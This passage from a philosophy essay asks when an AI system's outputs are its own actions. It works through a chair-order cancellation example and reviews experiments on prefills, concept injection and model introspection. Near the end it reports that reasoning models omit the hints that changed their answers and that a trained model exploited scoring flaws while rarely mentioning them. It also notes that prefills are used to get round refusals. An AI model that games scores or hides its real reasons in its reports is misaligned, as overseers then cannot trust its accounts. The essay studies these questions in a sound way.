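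Another part of the complaint is that a law programmers supply is not one the system gives itself. But a nurse didn't invent the duties of nursing either. On Korsgaard's view, she gives herself the law by choosing in accordance with it and valuing herself as a nurse. For a machine, the corresponding question would be whether it uses the principle to decide between courses of action or only produces behaviour that happens to fit it. A machine that does use the principle might still lack anything like the nurse's valuing of herself as a nurse. It would then not constitute itself in Korsgaard's sense, though it could still act in the way she thinks animals do.

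### One email, four histories

The email cancelling the chairs could have come about in several ways.

- **The insertion.** The operator types the cancellation into the system's output, and the software sends it.
- **The slip.** The system is writing to confirm the order. The network makes "confirm" much more probable than "cancel", but the sampling procedure happens to pick "cancel".
- **The role.** The operator has told the system to play a ruthless purchasing manager, and it writes what such a manager would write.
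- **The plan.** The operator has asked the system to organise an office move within a budget. It works out that the chairs will arrive too late, finds cheaper ones in stock, and makes a plan to order those and cancel the others.

In each case, let the agent be the network with its software. The three main criteria then give roughly these verdicts:

| History | Causal theory | Bratman's planning theory | Korsgaard's constructivism |
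|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Not its action | No plan of its own | A force working on it |
| Slip | Its action, but it cancels unintentionally | Contrary to its plan | A force working in it |
| Role | Intentional, if it represents the email as real | Planned, perhaps under a policy of following instructions | Its own, if some principle limits the role |
| Plan | Intentional | Planned, but not clearly self-governed | Its own, if it treats similar orders alike |

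The insertion is like the jolt at the party. The email would have gone out whatever goals the system had, so sending it fails List's first test for causal control. But the inserted words become part of the network's input, and the system may go on to defend the cancellation. That defence could be its own action even though the cancellation was not. Experimenters have inserted text in this way to find out when a model will disown it.

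The slip resembles Davidson's example of a man who spills his coffee because he thinks it is tea. The system meant to write to the supplier and did so, which makes the writing its action, but it didn't mean to cancel anything. The cancellation fails List's second test, because with the same aim the system would nearly always have confirmed the order.

The network computes each token from the text so far, so it may follow the slip with two sentences explaining why the firm no longer needs the chairs. If the system then reads the draft and sends it as a cancellation, a causal theorist could count the cancelling as intentional, since people also act on thoughts that came to them by chance. Korsgaard would ask whether the two sentences gave a reason that the system would also apply to the next order, or only made the email read smoothly.

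When a system playing a ruthless manager sends an email that cancels an order, whether it does so on purpose depends on how it represents its situation. An actor who says "The wedding is off" on stage cancels nothing, but one who fires a gun that he knows to be loaded isn't excused because he was playing a murderer. Similarly, the system cancels the order on purpose if it has the information that a real supplier will receive the email and this helps to guide what it does, but by accident if it represents the whole exchange as fiction. In either case, the system need not share the manager's ruthlessness. One could test this by having the role call for fraud. If the system would then drop the role, something other than the role governs what it does, and on Korsgaard's criterion that makes playing the role more like doing a job than being possessed. A system that would do anything a role suggested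 would be closer to Frankfurt's wanton.

The system's plan is the strongest reason to count the email as its own action. The system would have kept the order if the cheaper chairs had sold out, so it was guiding the process much as Frankfurt's coasting driver guides his car. The plan also does what Bratman says plans do, since it settles a question, raises new ones about delivery, and rules out some options, such as booking a van for the first set of chairs. This assumes that the plan produced the email. Millière and Buckner report that the reasoning a model writes out can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is right, so a written plan is not enough to meet Davidson's Challenge.

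Self-governance requires more. For Bratman, the system would need a policy about which goals to treat as reasons, and the policy would get its authority from helping to hold the system's life together over time. If the software deletes everything when the move is over, such a policy has little to hold together. Korsgaard's criterion doesn't require the plan to last, but it does require the system to treat its reason as a reason. Suppose the desks were just as late as the chairs, but the system kept the desk order because the operator had phrased that request more cheerfully. Then lateness was not really its reason for cancelling the chairs. This worry is serious because, as Millière and Buckner note, trivial rewording can make a model's performance collapse.

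### Goals that somebody else chose

In the last history, the operator set the goal and the developers trained the system to pursue such goals. Neither fact shows that the cancellation wasn't the system's action. When an employee cancels an order because her manager told her to, she still cancels it, and does so intentionally.

An AI system's output might be its action without being fully its own. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, say that an autonomous agent's values must be genuinely its own and not the result of manipulation or oppression. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under strongly oppressive socialisation, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. Formosa and his co-authors also deny that these systems have even basic agency,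 but the comparison itself suggests only that they lack autonomy. A woman whose upbringing taught her to defer to her husband may lack autonomy when she votes as he wishes, but voting is still her action.

No child chooses her first values, so the origin of a system's values can't be what matters. A more important difference is that a child usually learns to criticise what she has learnt, and her criticisms can change how she lives. A language model may write an excellent criticism of its own tendency to flatter people and then flatter the next user, because nothing it writes changes the network unless developers use it in training. Notes that carry over from one task to the next could give its criticisms some lasting effect, so this obstacle depends on how people build the system, not on its being artificial.

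Operators also keep a kind of control that parents lose. If an operator watched every step and rewrote the system's goals until it produced the email he wanted, he would be like the neurophysiologist who decides each time whether his patient's arm will move. If he could have done this but never did, he would be like Frankfurt's idle bystander, and the email could still be the system's own action.

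Keshet, like Chakraborty and Bhuyan, leaves moral responsibility with the people who build and use these systems. That is compatible with saying that the system cancelled the order for chairs. When an employee wrongly cancels an order, the supplier can complain to her employer without denying that she did it. If an AI system takes her place, the employer may be the only one it makes sense to complain to.

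## What do experiments show about the sources of a language model's outputs?

If an operator types a cancellation into an AI system's draft, the system may then explain why cancelling was sensible. That explanation would be poor evidence that the system had decided to cancel, because people also explain choices they never made.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a conjuror's trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials, or at most 26 per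 cent counting people who later claimed to have noticed. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One participant said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that people often didn't notice when the option they had chosen was switched for another, an effect they call choice blindness. These people explained the switched choices about as confidently and specifically as their real ones. They may still have had reasons for their original choices. But someone can sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice, so we can't find out why a language model wrote something just by asking it.

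### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked models about words they hadn't chosen and also changed their activations. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model's network computes for every token the model reads, and the network uses them to process later tokens. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the activations just before a model answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for similar requests about other words. He could then add this pattern to the model's activations during a different task, a method he calls concept injection. If he added enough of it, the model started talking about bread.

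In the experiment most relevant to action, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He wrote the model's answer himself (developers call this a prefill), using an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but injected the concept of bread while the model was processing the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. The model then often answered that it had meant to say "bread", and invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

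Lindsey ran this test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used another model to measure how often the answers called the word accidental. Comparisons with trials in which he injected nothing or an unrelated concept showed that the effect wasn't due merely to disturbing the network. Injecting the matching concept after the prefill, while the model processed the question about what it had meant, did not have a similar effect. He also checked that models could still copy out the original sentence during an injection.

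Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. Anthropic has since released newer models, so we can't tell from these results how well current models do.

The conversation's text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's answer can't have depended only on whether "bread" suited the sentence. It also depended on what the network had computed before the word appeared. The original version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025, suggests a fairly simple mechanism where part of the network compares the word with what the earlier activations had predicted.

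This bears on Anscombe's idea that an agent knows what she is doing without observing herself. The model's answer depended partly on its own earlier states, which a reader of the conversation could not see. But Anscombe's practical knowledge must be true, and after the injection the model's answer was false. Lindsey had still supplied the word, like a neurophysiologist who moves a patient's arm and also makes her think she had meant to move it. Accepting an output as one's own therefore doesn't make it one's own action. The experiment also does not show whether the earlier states would have caused the word if nobody had inserted it, as the causal theory requires.

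The word "bread" stands out after an unrelated sentence much more than one face does after another, which may be why Lindsey's models seem better than people at noticing tampering with their choices. Anthropic also trains its models to resist prefills, because people use them to get round the models' refusals. Wang and Mahajan (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted answers that went against preferences a model had expressed consistently. When they prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to look for tampering, it detected 9 to 35 per cent of these answers and never wrongly reported a genuine answer as inserted. These rates are closer to people's rates with the photographs, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

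### Checking afterwards

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked more closely at how a model detects inserted text. The researchers asked Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but they wrote the first words of its answer, "Haggis is", themselves. They then had the model report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

A model caches some of its intermediate results for each token as it processes a conversation. G. and Lindsey replaced the results cached for the open-ended request with those from a request to describe haggis. The words of the conversation stayed the same, but the cached results now matched an answer about haggis. They tried this on five topics where the model reliably detected the insertion. Before the replacement, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to the verdict that someone had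 inserted the text. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

The researchers could also make the model disown an answer it had written. When the model chose its own food, they replaced its stored results with those from the request about haggis, and it reported that someone had inserted the beginning of its answer. This worked at some point in the process for all eight subjects they tried.

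The replacement worked even when made after the model had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict. So the model seems to compare its answer with the earlier results only when it has to report on them. In this it resembles someone checking a finished letter against her notes more than Anscombe's man at the pump, who knows what he is doing as he does it. The comparison still lets the model disown some insertions, provided nobody has altered the earlier results.

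G. and Lindsey found another difference between a model's own text and other text, without asking the model anything. They measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model gives almost all the probability to one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Each of five models had lower entropy when processing its own answers than when processing the others' answers. The difference was clear in models with about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, but almost absent in those with about 2 billion. It was also essentially absent in models trained only to predict text.

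This second effect could matter for guidance, since a system that treats its own words differently from other people's has a way to detect when someone else has taken over. But the effect may only reflect how predictable a model finds its own writing. G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising text lowers entropy, and that increasing the network's internal representation of surprise raises it. The explicit verdict about inserted text used a different mechanism, since it didn't change when they limited the replacement to the part of the results that concerned surprise and entropy.

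The researchers also had Llama write as a pirate, a scientist and several other characters. Its entropy was lower when it processed text in the same character that had written it, and lowest when that character was its usual assistant. This gives some support to the idea that training ties a network more closely to one character than to the others it can play. But the network has also had the most practice with the assistant's style, so the result doesn't show that the assistant is the agent and the pirate only a role. The experiments also used simple conversations, whereas an AI agent handling a firm's correspondence has to read a lot of other people's text between its own steps.

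### An anomaly called "apple"

Lindsey also told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own mention of the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the models Anthropic had released to the public never reported one.

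Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer where they injected the concept, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. Llama's highest rates were 31.7 per cent for reporting an injection and 12.9 per cent for naming the right concept. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of the wrong concepts Qwen named.

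If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without detecting what it is. On their view, a model eventually names the right concept because the injection makes it likely to talk about that concept. Two further findings support this. Right answers came later in Qwen's replies than wrong ones. Also, when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, Qwen detected injections about as often but, at many layers, mentioned the right concept much less often.

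They also found that injections could make Qwen answer yes when it should have answered no. At one setting, it claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than this at the same setting, so the bias doesn't seem to explain all of those reports. At many other layers, however, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection, so its reports about itself at those layers are weak evidence of introspection.

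Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, obtained a more favourable result with a smaller Qwen model. They injected a concept earlier in the conversation and removed the injection before asking about it. The model initially gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3 per cent. This rose to 39.9 per cent when they included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, while the probability of a false "yes" rose only from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent.

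Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, and they read its predictions from a layer near the end of the network. With the most favourable prompt, it gave the right answer a probability of 99.9 per cent for programming and 89 per cent for death, but it never identified cats or bread. Across all nine concepts, its answers carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept.

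So information about the concept can survive in the network after the injection stops. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this doesn't show the model recognises the concept through introspection, because an earlier injection could still make the right word more likely. That seems fair. Picking from a list is also easier than naming a concept without help, and the result depended heavily on the prompt, so we should be cautious about calling it a settled ability.

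These findings don't directly undermine the prefill experiment. The question there was whether a particular word matched what the network had computed earlier, and the injection had to match the word to have its full effect. A model might be able to make this comparison without naming an injected concept, just as people often know that a name is wrong before they can think of the right one. But if a model reports that something strange influenced its email, the findings suggest we should take that report more seriously than its account of what the influence was.

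### The rabbit at the end of the line

Even if a model can't accurately describe its earlier states, some of them might work like intentions. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes five marks of human intentions, drawing largely on Bratman:

- They direct behaviour instead of describing how things are.
- They can concern the next second or the next decade.
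- They can be as specific as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job.
- They commit us to one option, and we don't reconsider them without a reason.
- They shape further planning, as plans do in Bratman's theory.

Williams looks for these marks in two kinds of internal representation. One comes from work by Eric Todd and colleagues on how models learn a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model answers "down". Todd and colleagues extracted a pattern of activations, called a function vector, that helps the model produce opposites. When they added it while the model processed only the word "common", the model answered "rare". The pattern therefore seems to direct the model to do a kind of task rather than just represent a fact about the words.

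Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude to continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that the network already represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before it wrote any of the second. This representation helped to cause both the final word and the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

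This is good evidence against the idea that a model only ever computes its next word and nothing about later ones. Keshet's point that sampling is not choosing does not weaken this evidence, because the network represented the rhyme before any of the second line was sampled. The result also partly meets the requirements of the causal theory and Bratman's planning theory, since an earlier state with the right content guided what came next.

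Williams nevertheless thinks the result is mixed. He finds fairly strong evidence that these representations vary in how far ahead and how abstractly they apply, and that they play some part in planning. He thinks they fall short most clearly on commitment. One reason to agree is that the Anthropic researchers found that the network represented both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it started the poem's second line, and someone with two possible rhymes in mind hasn't yet decided between them.

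G. and Lindsey provide some further evidence about commitment. When they asked Llama 50 times to think of a food, it chose the same one much more often than a version trained only to predict text. When they made it start on a different food, its later predictions became less certain, which suggests that it had settled on a topic before it began. But the model may have only a strong habit, like a diner who always orders soup, and no particular commitment on each occasion. Bratman would also ask whether the model kept to its choice under pressure to change and gave it up when there was good reason to.

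Whether the representations direct behaviour also depends on how we define a function. On one view, a state has a function if it has certain effects. On a stricter view, the state must exist because it had those effects in the past, as hearts exist because they pump blood. Williams points out that when a model is only learning to predict existing text, it doesn't produce text of its own, so a state that later guides its writing may not have developed for that purpose. This problem is less serious for models whose developers also rewarded them for what they wrote.

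*Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, by Williams and several colleagues, argues that some models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of artists, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. This is compatible with Williams's mixed verdict, because intending to produce a particular line may need much less commitment than intending to retire at sixty.

### Ten lives for one

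An intention to end a line with "rabbit" tells us little about what a model values, if it values anything. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tried to find out by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving someone's life. They asked about each pair in both orders and fitted the answers to a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ²:

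> probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the difference between the utilities into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. They concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Some of the values they inferred were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

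Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell were much more sceptical in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They examined surveys meant to show which cultures' values a model shares, and found that models' answers changed with the format of the questions, that agreement with a culture on some issues didn't reliably predict agreement on others, and that telling models to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. They also revisited the comparison between lives in different countries, and found that the model's apparent preferences largely gave way to indifference when it could answer that the lives were equally valuable.

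The two sets of results are compatible. A model could rank outcomes consistently when it has to choose one, yet answer differently when it can decline to choose. In that case, the ranking might reflect faint associations that the forced choice brings out. Averaging over both orders of presenting the options also hides some instability, because a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between all the outcomes.

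Coherence may be necessary for valuing, but it isn't sufficient. A thermometer's readings are also consistently ordered, because they all lie on one scale, but a thermometer values nothing. Before attributing a preference to a model, we would also want to see that the preference affects what the model does when nobody is asking about preferences.

In 2026, Wang and Mahajan tested this to some extent, using only questions that models had already answered consistently. When they inserted an answer that a model would not have given, the model often moved back towards its usual answer without reporting the insertion. Differences in style mainly affected whether the model reported the insertion, while conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it moved back. So at least some of these preferences do more than determine a single reply. On Frankfurt's theory, though, moving back would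 not be enough for identification, because a wanton's strongest desire could have the same effect. Street would want to know whether the model treated the preference as a reason for anything else.

### Reasons that go unmentioned

A model's written reasoning can help meet Davidson's Challenge only if it shows why the model answered as it did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were answers suggested by the user, while others were placed in the question's hidden data or in a message about unauthorised access to the system. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

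When a hint had changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was often long and detailed, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six settings where it could get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2 per cent of the time. This shows that a model can learn to rely on something without learning to mention it. The models tested date from early 2025, and later ones may do better or worse.

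A hint may sometimes cause an answer without being the model's reason for it, as in the climber's case. It might make the answer more likely in the way that seeing the word "yellow" makes people quicker to think of a banana. The written reasoning may also have affected the answer even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, the reasoning might have narrowed four answers down to two, and the hint might have settled which of them the model gave.

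To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to change the considerations in the reasoning as well as the hint. Suppose the system that cancelled the chairs wrote that they would arrive too late, and its file included a note saying that the manager disliked the supplier. The experimenter could rerun the task once with an earlier delivery date, and once with the original date but without the note. If the system still cancelled the order when the chairs were due on time, but kept it when the note was missing, the late delivery was probably not why it cancelled.
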